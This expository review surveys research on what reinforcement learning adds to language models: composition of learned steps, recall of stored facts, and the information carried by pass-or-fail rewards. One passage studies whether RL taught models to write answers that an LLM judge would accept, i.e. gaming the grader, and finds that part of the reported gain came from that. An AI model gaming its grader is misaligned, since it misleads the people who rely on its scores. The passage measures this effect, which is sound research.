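To place a model, researchers first estimate pass@k with as many attempts as is practical, and check some of the correct answers for lucky guesses. They then break a reference solution into steps and test each step separately. The step score is the lowest of these success rates, since one unreliable step can ruin the whole solution. A model that completes three steps 99%, 95% and 40% of the time scores 40%.

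Researchers can also give the model the first t steps of a correct solution and see how often it finishes the rest:

composition gap = success rate after t given steps − success rate with no help

If a model solves 2% of problems alone but 70% when given the first two steps, the large gap suggests that it has trouble planning or starting the solution rather than carrying out the later steps.

Qu tested the framework with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying them in that order turns 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Each test problem used both operations in a sequence of two to four steps. The table shows pass@1 before and after the same GRPO training.

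| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving digits only | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| Moving digits, then 300 mixed sequences | 0.3 → 17.2% | 0.1 → 23.4% | 0.5 → 39.9% |
| Both operations separately | 0 → 0% | 0 → 47.6% | 0 → 0% |
| Both separately, then 100 mixed sequences | 6.4 → 45.2% | 54.8 → 97.9% | 4.6 → 31.1% |
| Both separately, then 300 mixed sequences | 75.1 → 98.8% | 96.0 → 98.9% | 19.2 → 86.8% |

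In the third row, all three models could perform each operation almost perfectly and none solved any test problem in 64 attempts, yet RL helped only Gemma. Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, and those rare successes were apparently enough for RL to build on. The result agrees with Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' finding that learning depends on how many successes the model samples in training.

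Most of the apparently conflicting results fit this pattern:

| Experiment | Could the model do the steps separately? | Did complete solutions turn up during RL? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2 to 10 operations | Yes | Often | More reliable, but no gain in pass@128 |
| Abdulsalam and colleagues, rewriting rules | Yes | Yes, at the easier levels | Learned shortcuts and used them on harder problems |
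| Yuan and colleagues, RL on pairs | Yes | Yes | Learned combinations and extended them |
| Qu, both operations separately | Yes | Only for Gemma | Only Gemma improved |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues, no two-part examples | Yes | Not reported | No improvement |
| Sun and colleagues, separate skills | Partly | Training contained no combined problems | Little improvement on combined problems |

Anyone can use the framework to explain a failure afterwards by saying that successes were too rare, so it needs predictions made before training. Qu proposes making such predictions but doesn't yet offer a principled way to set the boundaries between regimes. Testing the steps separately added little in these experiments. It did not distinguish Gemma from the other two models, and some models in the second row used the addition step correctly in complete solutions but scored almost zero when tested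 on it alone. Qu acknowledges that the success rate on complete solutions may be enough to predict the outcome.

### Mid-training as preparation

If RL needs some successes to start from, mid-training can supply them. In Qu's experiment, training on 100 worked sequences raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 0 to 6.4%, and RL then raised it to 45.2%. RL achieved nothing without this extra training, so the small gain before RL understates how much the training helped.

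Zhang and colleagues compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and RL. RL uses a lot of compute because the model has to generate its own training material. They estimate that one RL problem with six rollouts of 2,048 tokens takes as much compute as mid-training on about 20,000 tokens. Both stages used problems with 11 to 14 operations. Giving RL 20% of the compute produced the best pass@1 in that range, while giving it 80% produced better results on harder problems. Combining the two stages beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

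In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a more realistic model, with 1 billion parameters, on 50 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and other material, and applied RL to checkpoints along the way. After only 4 billion tokens, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18% in the runs that worked, but some runs between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone matched the usual sequence of SFT followed by RL.

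Results on the harder MATH problems were weaker. A model four times as large scored higher both before and after RL but did not gain more from it. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the smaller model's pretraining increased the gain from RL much more. This fits the small-scale experiments, in which RL depended on what the model had already practised.

Bansal and colleagues also found that RL applied directly to a checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When SFT came first, SFT raised pass@32 and the subsequent RL slightly lowered it. They conclude that RL by itself can expand what a model can do, and that the SFT stage causes sharpening. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because 32 attempts are too few to separate a new ability from a rare one. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@32 of only 28%. The experiment does show that the stage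 before RL affects whether RL raises or lowers pass@k at a moderate k.

### Longer training

ProRL, a training recipe from Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, runs RL for much longer than most academic experiments and on a wide range of tasks. It also periodically replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with a recent copy of the model being trained. In the idealised formula for sharpening, training with a penalty of β = 0.2 can multiply the odds of a correct answer by about 148. Starting again from the improved model can multiply them by 148 again, so three rounds give a factor of about 3.3 million, enough to raise a one-in-a-million chance to about 77%. The model still has to find correct answers by sampling, but each round makes them easier to find.

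Liu and colleagues, as cited by Abdulsalam and colleagues, argue that long training can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. Zhang and colleagues note that the clearest gains came on synthetic reasoning tasks where the base model was weak. This fits the edge-of-competence explanation, since such tasks leave room for improvement and a varied set is likely to include some that the model can occasionally solve.

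ProRL is still weaker evidence of new procedures than the rewriting experiment, because it started from a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows everything those answers taught it. Long training also doesn't guarantee new procedures. The overtraining study found that a model can lose solutions when it keeps practising problems it has mastered. Krishnamurthy and colleagues say that perhaps the most important open question their work raises is how RL might go beyond selecting and refining existing methods.

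### New mathematics

The most impressive results come from much larger systems. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof (*OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, The Decoder, May 2026). The problem was still open, so the model can't have copied the solution from its training data.

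This shows that systems whose training includes RL are not limited to repeating solutions that people have already found. But a proof that is new to mathematicians can still be within the base model's reach. A base model can combine ideas from its training data in ways that no person has written down, and a rare attempt might contain the decisive step. A new proof from the finished system therefore does not test Yue and colleagues' claim, which is about what the base model could produce with enough attempts.

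RL is also only one part of such a system, and any of the following could also explain the result. Pretraining supplies the mathematics, and mid-training and fine-tuning may supply worked proofs and ways of approaching a problem. When the system runs, it may reason at length, make many attempts, use tools or check its own drafts. People choose the problem and decide which outputs deserve attention.

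A single success is especially hard to interpret if the system can make many attempts and recognise a good one. Suppose the model finds the key idea once in 10,000 attempts before RL and once in 100 afterwards. With 50,000 attempts, the model would have had a better than 99% chance of finding it even before RL. RL would have cut the expected number of attempts by a factor of 100, which might decide whether anyone makes the discovery at all, but it would not have created the ability.

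To isolate RL's contribution, researchers would have to run the checkpoint from before RL on the same problem, with the same tools, compute budget and method of checking proofs, which outsiders can't do with an internal model. If that checkpoint never came close, researchers would still need to find out whether it lacked a particular step or only failed to put the steps together.

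## Does RL add facts, or improve access to stored ones?

A model also fails a question when it can't produce a fact the answer depends on. If the fact is missing from its weights, combining familiar steps in a new way will rarely help. Yet RL makes models noticeably better at answering factual questions, including ones about facts that were not in the RL data. Most of the evidence suggests that RL makes stored facts easier to produce, although the reported gains also partly reflect changes in answer style and perhaps some better guessing.

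### Absent facts and inaccessible facts

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model never learned the fact or learned it and failed to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to tell the two apart with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

In two tests of whether it had stored a fact, the model saw the Wikipedia text up to just before the answer. It had to complete the sentence in one test and answer a question about it in the other. The recall test had four questions, two in each direction, without the text. For the Oasis fact, the two directions would be where the band first played and which band first played at the Boardwalk. The model gave eight responses to each item and passed if more than half of the gradable ones were correct. A fact counted as stored if the model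 passed either storage test, and as known only if it passed all four recall questions.

By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them without reasoning. Small models more often lacked facts altogether. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had neither stored nor worked out fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

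The definitions create part of this gap, because one success is enough to count a fact as stored, while recall requires four. If a model passed each question for 92% of the stored facts, and the results were independent, it would pass all four for only 72%. The surrounding text may also help a model work out an answer it hasn't memorised, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

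A comparison of rare and popular facts avoids the first problem, since the same rules apply to both groups. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-read ones. Of the stored facts, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Nearly all the models also did worse on reversed questions, but not when the correct answer appeared among several options. Models can therefore often recognise an answer they fail to produce.

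### Recall with and without reasoning

Some models can run with reasoning on or off, so researchers can test how reasoning affects recall without changing the weights. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared the two modes in two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B, using two sets of 1,000 factual questions. Most of the questions required a single fact and no deduction. Reasoning still raised pass@k for every model, and the gap often widened as the number of attempts grew to 100. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult questions, reasoning nearly doubled some pass@k scores.

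Reasoning can't have added these facts to the weights, so this is good evidence that models hold facts they seldom produce when answering directly. Sampling a hundred wrong direct answers therefore doesn't show that a fact is absent, because the same model might produce it after writing a few related sentences.

Part of the benefit comes from the extra computation. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing more text before the answer gives it more computation to use. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other set. Writing the sentence only once helped less. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit shrank beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

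The content of the reasoning matters too. Without reasoning, the model gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. The researchers then turned reasoning off and put the facts from such lists into the prompt, leaving out any statement that gave away the answer. The model again named Birendra, but it failed when they replaced the facts with filler of similar length. Across both question sets, the extracted facts recovered most of the gain in pass@k. Reasoning that contained false facts led to a correct answer less often.

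Reasoning might also raise pass@k by making the model try a wider range of guesses. Calderon and colleagues tested this and found that reasoning made the answers of models designed for it more consistent. It also recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that these models had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5 to 20% of those they had not stored. This difference fits the idea that reasoning improves recall, but it could also arise because facts a model never stored are harder to guess.

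### Finding a fact through its category

These experiments compare a model with itself, so they don't show what RL contributed. Zhang, Kaniselvan and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Hierarchical Knowledge in LLMs*, proposed that RL teaches models a way to search their stored knowledge. They mainly studied classification systems, where each entry belongs to a category that belongs to a larger one.

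One question asks what code 57.95 means in a system for medical procedures. The options are a procedure to relieve pressure in the eye, replacement of a urinary catheter, fusion of a joint and a heart biopsy. When DeepSeek-V3 had to answer with only a letter, it chose the eye procedure. DeepSeek-R1 first recalled that codes 55 to 59 cover the urinary system and that 57 covers the bladder, then chose the catheter replacement.

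The researchers then used a structured prompt to tell both models to recall the code's category and subdivisions, assess each option and answer last. The prompt contained no facts about the codes. The table shows accuracy on the whole set of medical questions, based on the most common answer from three runs.

| Prompt | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only the letter | 54.1% | 77.8% | 23.7 points |
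| Give the answer, then an explanation | 63.2% | 79.0% | 15.8 |
| Recall the category, assess the options, then answer | 71.7% | 79.2% | 7.5 |

V3 evidently held much of the knowledge it had seemed to lack. But besides guiding a search through categories, the structured prompt was the only one of the three that had V3 write its reasoning before the answer, whereas R1 reasoned first under all three. It also included an instruction to rule out options, which can replace precise recall when there are only four choices. Anyone who knows that codes beginning with 57 concern the bladder can answer the example question without knowing what 57.95 means.

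Open questions avoid the problem with elimination because they have no answer options. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works, the structured prompt reduced R1's lead over V3 from 8.3 points to zero. But it did not narrow the gap between two versions of Kimi-K2, where the reasoning model led by 7.3 points with the direct prompt and 8.6 with the structured one.

The comparison shows that a trained reasoning model retrieves facts that its counterpart can also retrieve with guidance. It doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because R1's training also included SFT.

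### Longer searches and distilled models

If reasoning models have learned to search better, their advantage should grow when a question requires more steps through a hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues tested this with pairs of patent codes. The model had to find the closest category containing both codes and write the path from each code up to that category. They scored the paths from 0 to 1, based on whether the right categories appeared in the right order.

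When the two paths had two steps in total, V3 scored 0.865 and R1 0.725. R1 was ahead from four steps onwards, and led by 0.107 at six. Each depth had only 20 questions, but a larger test with categories from Wikipedia gave a similar result, with V3 ahead by 0.083 at two steps and R1 by 0.054 at six. R1's advantage therefore appears when the model has to recall a longer sequence of linked facts, and is not a general improvement in memory. This resembles the gains from RL on longer chains of operations.

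Distillation improved recall less on the medical codes. The next table compares four models based on Qwen2.5-32B. The distilled model learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, and the reasoning model is QwQ-32B, whose training included both SFT and RL.

| Model | Medical codes, letter only | Medical codes, structured prompt | PopQA, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 22.1% | 40.4% | 28.1% |
| Distilled | 37.5% | 44.7% | 33.2% |
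| Instruction-tuned | 37.9% | 46.9% | 30.2% |
| Reasoning | 48.2% | 50.5% | 38.6% |

The base model's score of 22.1% is below the 25% expected from random guessing, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. Part of the other models' lead may therefore come from giving answers in a usable format more often.

To see why the distilled model did worse than the reasoning model, the researchers read 40 of its wrong answers. In 80% of them, the model wrote words such as "wait" but kept its first guess, and in the rest it moved between options before choosing a wrong one. They conclude that distillation copies the appearance of self-correction without the ability to search. That may be true of the medical codes, but 40 wrong answers can't show how often the model corrected itself successfully. On PopQA, the distilled model did better than the instruction-tuned one, so distillation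 can sometimes improve recall.

### Do the stored facts look the same inside the model?

Zhang and colleagues also compared activations inside the models. They gave each model a question, such as what medical code 87.15 means, and separately a statement containing the answer (a contrast radiogram of the sinus). For each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between a trained model's activations and the base model's, which is 1 if the activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

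In the first version of the paper, similarity was 0.85 to 0.92 for statements in most layers but fell to between 0.65 and 0.73 for questions in the middle layers. The researchers inferred that RL changes how a model processes a question while leaving its stored facts mostly intact. The revised version reports a much smaller difference:

| Compared with base Qwen2.5-32B | Questions | Statements |
|---|---|---|
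| Instruction-tuned | 0.966 | 0.976 |
| Reasoning | 0.950 | 0.961 |
| Distilled | 0.808 | 0.892 |

For the reasoning model, both averages are close to 1 and differ by only 0.011. The difference is in the direction expected if training mainly changes access, but it is so small that it is weak evidence for this. The instruction-tuned model shows almost the same difference, so the difference isn't specific to reasoning models. High similarity also doesn't prove that the facts are unchanged, because a small change in activations can change the next token.

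### RL without visible reasoning

In all these comparisons, a model may recall more only because it writes more before answering. Yang and colleagues ruled out that explanation by telling models to answer with only a single name or phrase, without reasoning. They trained three instruction-tuned models with GRPO, using five rollouts per question and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged the answers, so one could earn the reward even if its wording differed from the reference.

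They also removed test questions that overlapped with the training questions. A program found similar training questions for each test question, and a language model checked whether any pair asked for the same fact. This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches. The table shows accuracy with greedy decoding before and after RL.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
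|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 → 69.9% | 30.2 → 46.4% | 23.5 → 31.4% | 5.4 → 4.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54.9 → 65.9% | 22.8 → 36.9% | 21.1 → 27.5% | 3.6 → 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.4 → 59.9% | 21.4 → 34.1% | 17.0 → 22.3% | 4.2 → 3.9% |

The reported gain of about 27% is the average of these twelve relative changes. Without SimpleQA, the average gain is about 36%, or 10 percentage points. RL also raised a 72B model's score on Natural Questions from 34.6% to 49.6%, so the effect is not limited to small models. Taking the most common of 32 answers from a model without RL training hardly helped, because its most common answer was often wrong.

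The filter removed a test question only if a training question had the same subject and relation. "Who wrote the Harry Potter books?" could stay in the test set even if "Who created Hermione Granger?" was in the training set. RL might then have made "J.K. Rowling" a more likely answer to any question about an author. This could explain a few correct answers, but probably not a gain of 13 to 16 points on Natural Questions. Training on one set of questions also improved results on the others, except for SimpleQA.

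### Which answers does RL repair?

To find out where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues took the test questions each model had failed before RL and sampled 128 answers to each question from the pre-RL model. On Natural Questions, RL corrected about 52% of the failures for which 9 to 16 samples were correct, and about 84% of those with at least 65 correct samples. It still corrected 6 to 13% of the failures with no correct samples.

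These last repairs don't require new facts, because a model that fails a question 128 times may still have a small chance of answering it correctly. Some may also be luck, because almost any change to a model turns some wrong answers into right ones.

The pass@k results also fit sharpening. After RL, the models did as well with one or two attempts as they had with 16 or 32 before it. By 256 attempts, the gap between the trained and untrained models had narrowed substantially on all three sets where RL helped. However, some of the untrained models' successes in later attempts may be lucky guesses at years, countries or common surnames.

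Training on SimpleQA did not improve the models' performance on it. They answered about 4% of its questions correctly before training, so most groups of five rollouts probably contained no correct answer and gave GRPO no signal. But sparse rewards can't be the whole explanation, because training on the other question sets did not help with SimpleQA either. If the models had stored many of its facts and only needed better access, that training should have helped them recall some, so models of this size probably never learned most of those facts.

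### Why the hardest questions help most

Yang and colleagues also asked which training questions matter. They sampled 128 answers to each question before RL and sorted the questions by the number of correct ones. They then trained a separate model on each group, using the same number of questions, and calculated

recovery = (accuracy after training on the group − accuracy before) / (accuracy after training on all data − accuracy before)

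| Correct answers in 128 samples | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| 3 to 64 | 70% |
| 65 or more | 31% |

The percentages add up to 184% because each comes from a separate training run. Suppose that training on all the data raises accuracy from 30% to 46%. Training only on the hardest questions would then raise it to about 43%, only on the middle group to 41%, and only on the easiest to 35%. The hardest questions made up about 18% of the data, and the paper's abstract describes them as driving about 83% of the gain. Training on the middle group alone achieved 70% of the gain, so the abstract's figure doesn't mean that the other questions contributed only 17%. The model seems to learn much the same thing from each group, and training on the hardest two combined matched training on all the data.

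GRPO can learn from questions the model never answered correctly in 128 attempts because training gave the model 40 more attempts at each one, five in each of eight passes through the data. If the model has a 0.5% chance of success on each attempt, it has about a 53% chance of giving no correct answer in 128 attempts, and an 18% chance of giving at least one in the next 40. Out of a thousand such questions, it would answer about 180 correctly at least once during training, even if it did not improve along the way. The model learns less from the easiest questions because all five attempts are often correct, which gives GRPO no signal.

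Training on SimpleQA, whose questions are harder still, achieved almost nothing, so harder questions aren't always better. The edge-of-competence explanation would predict this result.

### Better recall, or better answers for the marker?

Yang and colleagues used the same language model to reward answers during RL and to grade the test, so RL could have taught the models to write wrong answers that this judge would accept. To check, they compared its grades with human grades on 100 outputs from before RL and 100 from after. The judge never accepted an answer that people rejected, which the researchers take as evidence that the models had not learned to exploit it.

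The judge did reject some answers that people accepted, and it did so less often after RL:

| Correct answers out of 100 | Before RL | After RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the judge | 45 | 59 | 14 |
| Marked by people | 56 | 64 | 8 |

In this sample, six of the 14 points came from answers becoming easier for the judge to accept. The sample is too small to estimate that share reliably, and the eight-point gain under human grading could be due to chance. Still, the headline gains probably overstate how much recall improved.

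Ma and Hewitt (2026) show the same effect more clearly in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on TriviaQA and let it reason before answering. An answer earned the full reward if it exactly matched a reference answer, and half if it was longer but contained the reference. They measured exact matches and a more lenient score, for which another language model picked out the main answer before the comparison.

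| Test | Exact match | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5 → 63.6% | 60.1 → 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0 → 18.2% | 30.7 → 34.9% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 7.5 → 17.0% | 25.5 → 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 1.8 → 3.3% | 3.5 → 4.1% |

On TriviaQA, about 17 points of the 27-point gain disappear under the lenient score, because the model had often already given the correct answer within a longer phrase. The remaining 9.9 points are better evidence of improved recall. On SimpleQA, the gain under the lenient score was not statistically significant, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' failure on similar questions.

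Separating recall from guessing is harder. Ma and Hewitt found that the trained model's reasoning was only slightly longer, averaging 107 tokens compared with the original model's 94, and not obviously better. In many cases the trained model reached the right answer sooner. Asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model mentioned Rabindranath Tagore and then gave a different wrong name, while the trained model immediately wrote Rudyard Kipling. Asked about Canada's first woman prime minister, the original model answered that there had never been one, while the trained model named Kim Campbell.

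Both correct answers must have come from information in the weights, unless the training questions supplied them. But that information need not include the specific fact. A model might have stored only that a book is about British India, and name the best-known author on that subject. RL rewards a correct guess as much as exact recall. Asking Calderon and colleagues' four questions before and after RL would help tell the two apart, because a model that guesses correctly in one direction is unlikely to also answer the reversed question correctly.

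### Training on apparently unseen facts

In the revised version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues tried to separate learning facts from learning to recall them. They searched Dolma, a public collection of pretraining text, for passages where the subject and answer of a PopQA question appear close together. They took training candidates from the questions with no such passages and test candidates from those with more than 100, and kept only questions that Qwen3-8B had failed in three runs.

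The training and test questions also covered different relations. The 731 training questions were about directors, screenwriters, producers, authors and genres, while the 208 test questions were mainly about composers, parents and capitals. A model therefore could not pass the test by memorising the training answers.

The researchers chose the test questions so that accuracy started at zero. SFT on the training answers raised it to 0.96% (two questions), and GRPO raised it to 10.1% (21 questions). The researchers conclude that practice on rare facts improved access to common facts that the model had already stored.

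Qwen3-8B's developers used their own data and have not published it, so Dolma is an uncertain guide to what the model was trained on before RL. A fact missing from Dolma could still be in Qwen3-8B's data, and a search for exact names can miss alternative spellings. Two names can also appear together often without the text stating the fact that connects them. The main conclusion depends little on whether the training facts were new to the model, because the test facts were not in the RL data and GRPO could not have taught them directly.

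Guessing is a more serious concern. At least 25 of the 208 test questions asked for an occupation, religion, sport or country, where a few common answers cover many cases. With only 21 correct answers in total, better guesses on such questions could explain much of the gain. The training reward also accepted any response that contained a right answer, which could encourage the model to name several candidates. GRPO allowed up to 10,000 tokens, while the SFT examples contained only short answers, so some of GRPO's advantage may come from reasoning before answering.

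The result is still useful because it agrees with the much larger gains that Yang and colleagues found on facts outside the RL data. The experiment tests whether practice on some facts improves recall of others. We would need a different experiment to test whether the reward can also store a fact that the model has never seen.

### Does learning from wrong answers matter?

The two research groups disagree about whether GRPO improves recall partly by also learning from wrong rollouts, which RFT does not do. On the three question sets where RL helped, Yang and colleagues found average gains of about 10 points for GRPO, 4 for RFT and 3 for ordinary SFT. They attribute GRPO's lead to combining fresh rollouts with feedback from wrong ones.

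Their RFT, however, sampled new answers only once per pass through the training data. With 10,000 questions in batches of 128, GRPO made about 78 updates in the same time and used fresh rollouts throughout. The comparison therefore changed two things at once. Zhang and colleagues varied them separately in their experiment with the 208 test questions:

| Training method | Correct answers | Accuracy |
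|---|---|---|
| SFT on reference answers | 2 | 1.0% |
| RFT with one fixed set of rollouts | 5 | 2.4% |
| GRPO with one fixed set of rollouts | 7 | 3.4% |
| GRPO with new rollouts each pass | 16 | 7.7% |
| RFT with repeatedly refreshed rollouts | 20 | 9.6% |
| GRPO with continually refreshed rollouts | 21 | 10.1% |

Refreshing the rollouts made a large difference with either method. GRPO got two more questions right than RFT when both used fixed rollouts, and one more when both refreshed them, which suggests that wrong rollouts contributed little. But the 95% interval for the one-question difference runs from −3.9 to 4.8 points, so the test could easily have missed an advantage nearly half as large as GRPO's total gain.

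Frequent sampling probably explains at least part of GRPO's lead in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Repeating their RFT runs with new rollouts at every update would show how much. That share may also depend on the task. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' rewriting problems, models trained with RFT copied invalid shortcuts that happened to appear in successful solutions. A direct answer of one or two words has few steps in which such errors could occur, so penalising wrong rollouts may matter less for recalling a fact than for learning a long procedure.

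## Can a pass-or-fail reward write a new fact into the weights?

If a fact never appeared in a model's training text, better recall can't help, so the reward would have to supply the fact. A pass-or-fail reward can do this when there are few possible answers, or when the model already assigns a fairly high probability to the right one. It is extremely inefficient for most names, dates and numbers, because each reward carries so little information.

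### How much information does a reward carry?

Researchers measure information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model gets a question right with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass-or-fail reward provides an average of 1 bit of information when the model's probability of passing, p, is 50%. The average falls towards zero as failure becomes almost certain, because another failure is expected. The essay *bits per sample* compares this with the −log₂ p bits that a model can gain from seeing the correct answer.

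| Chance of a correct answer | Bits from pass or fail | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1 in 36,600 | 0.0005 | 15.2 |

The gap is wider per token, because the model may write thousands of tokens for each reward. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that pretraining offers about 3 bits per token in its later stages, compared with at most 0.0001 for RL with 10,000-token rollouts. These figures are upper limits, and a model may learn far less.

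*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the text of a rollout can't add to the information the reward gives about the correct answer. In the simplest form of RL, an update is a direction multiplied by an advantage. The direction depends on the current weights and the text of the rollout, which would both be the same with a different answer key. Only the advantage depends on the correct answer, so the update can't carry more information about that answer than the advantage does.

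### Guessing a birth date

Suppose a training question asks for the birth date of someone the model has never read about, and the date is equally likely to be any of 36,600 days (about a century). Identifying the right day takes log₂ 36,600, or about 15.2, bits of information. A model that guesses at random needs 36,600 rollouts on average to get its first correct answer, and about 25,400 to have an even chance of getting one.

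In groups of eight, that is an average of 4,575 groups before one contains a success. GRPO gets no signal from groups without a success, so the model doesn't learn to avoid the dates it has already tried. One success may not be enough to teach the date, because GRPO limits how far a single update moves each token's probability. A single sentence of training text that gives the date contains all 15.2 bits.

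A more detailed reward would help a lot. If it gave separate credit for the year, the month and the day, and the model kept each part once it had found it, random guessing would take about 108 rollouts on average. But whoever designs such a reward must already know the date, and could put it in a training sentence instead.

### Where the argument weakens

In practice, a model's guesses are seldom uniform. Suppose the model has read enough about the person's life to give the true date a probability of 1%. A group of eight rollouts then has about an 8% chance of including it, so RL could find it quickly. Pretraining has already supplied about 8.5 of the 15.2 bits, and the rewards need to supply only the other 6.6. There is therefore no sharp line between improving access to a fact and adding one.

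Some facts also have few possible answers. If the model only has to name the day of the week on which the person was born, a group of eight random guesses has a 71% chance of including the right one. RL could then teach the model a fact that was in none of its training text. Most of the questions in SimpleQA, on which factual RL failed, have far more possible answers.

Small amounts of information also add up over many rollouts. R1-Zero's training run produced about 5.3 million rollouts, whose pass-or-fail rewards could carry at most 5.3 million bits in total. That would be enough for about 350,000 birth dates, but only if every reward carried a full bit and concerned a birth date. At the estimated 3 bits per token, fewer than 2 million tokens of text could supply the same amount of information.

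Counting bits doesn't measure how useful they are. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, argues that most of the information in text concerns wording that matters little for succeeding at a task, whereas a reward concerns only success. On this view, RL can work well when the model needs a change of just a few bits, but it can't teach something like a whole language from scratch. The essay's evidence is that models gain less from imitating their own correct answers than from RL. Zhang and colleagues' small recall experiment is a counterexample, since RFT did almost as well as GRPO there when both used fresh rollouts.

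Mao and colleagues prove that choosing one of N finished training runs adds at most log₂ N bits of information about the correct answers, so choosing the best of eight adds at most three. Even one bit can be valuable, because it is enough to choose a perfect model over a poor one when both already exist. But if neither model contains a particular birth date, choosing between them cannot add it.

### Information from tools and error messages

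The limit on how much information an update can carry assumes that the rollout contains no outside information about the answer. This assumption fails when a model can search the web or run code. A search result can contain the full birth date, and an error message can identify the line where a program failed.

Standard RL makes little direct use of this text. *Search-R1* (2025), a method for training models to use a search engine, leaves the retrieved documents out of the loss because including them made training less stable and results worse. If the model finds a birth date in a document and copies it into a correct answer, the update makes that date more probable when the document is in the context. This mainly teaches the model to search and copy, although it might also make the date slightly more probable without the document.

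Training on the tool output changes what the model learns. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) trains models that solve tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. It keeps the usual GRPO loss on the model's commands and adds a small next-token loss on the terminal's responses, so the model can learn what its commands do even from a failed rollout. The table gives the share of attempts that solved a task in TerminalBench-2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks.

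| Starting model | Before RL | GRPO | GRPO and prediction of terminal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.3% | 5.2% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-8B after imitating expert examples | 5.6% | 7.6% | 7.9% |

GRPO alone helped the models solve more tasks but hardly improved their predictions of terminal output. The added loss made those predictions much better, including for commands that another model had written. The models therefore learned something about how terminals behave from this loss, which is like the one in pretraining, rather than from the reward. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) applies the same idea before RL by including tool output in SFT.

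Feedback can also show which part of an answer was wrong. In Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, the model first attempts a task. The training program then puts the feedback into the prompt and has the same model recalculate the probability of each token in its attempt. The advantage of a token is

log(probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

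If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.09, its advantage is about −2.3, while a token whose probability stays the same gets zero. GRPO would give both tokens the same advantage. On recent programming problems, the method reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with GRPO's 41.2%, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the rollouts.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) similarly trains a model to give its corrected answer on the first attempt, without seeing the feedback. If the feedback contained a birth date the model didn't know, methods like these could in principle store it in the weights. The date would come from the text of the feedback, and the training would be a form of distillation.

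### How small can the change be?

If a reward carries few bits, RL shouldn't need to change much in the model. Researchers can test this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W, the adapted version is

W′ = W + BA

where A and B are two narrow matrices, and researchers usually multiply BA by a constant. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 1, the smallest setting, A is a single row and B a single column, so the adapter has only 8,192 numbers. A reduces the incoming activations to one number, which determines how much of the fixed pattern in B the adapter adds to the result.

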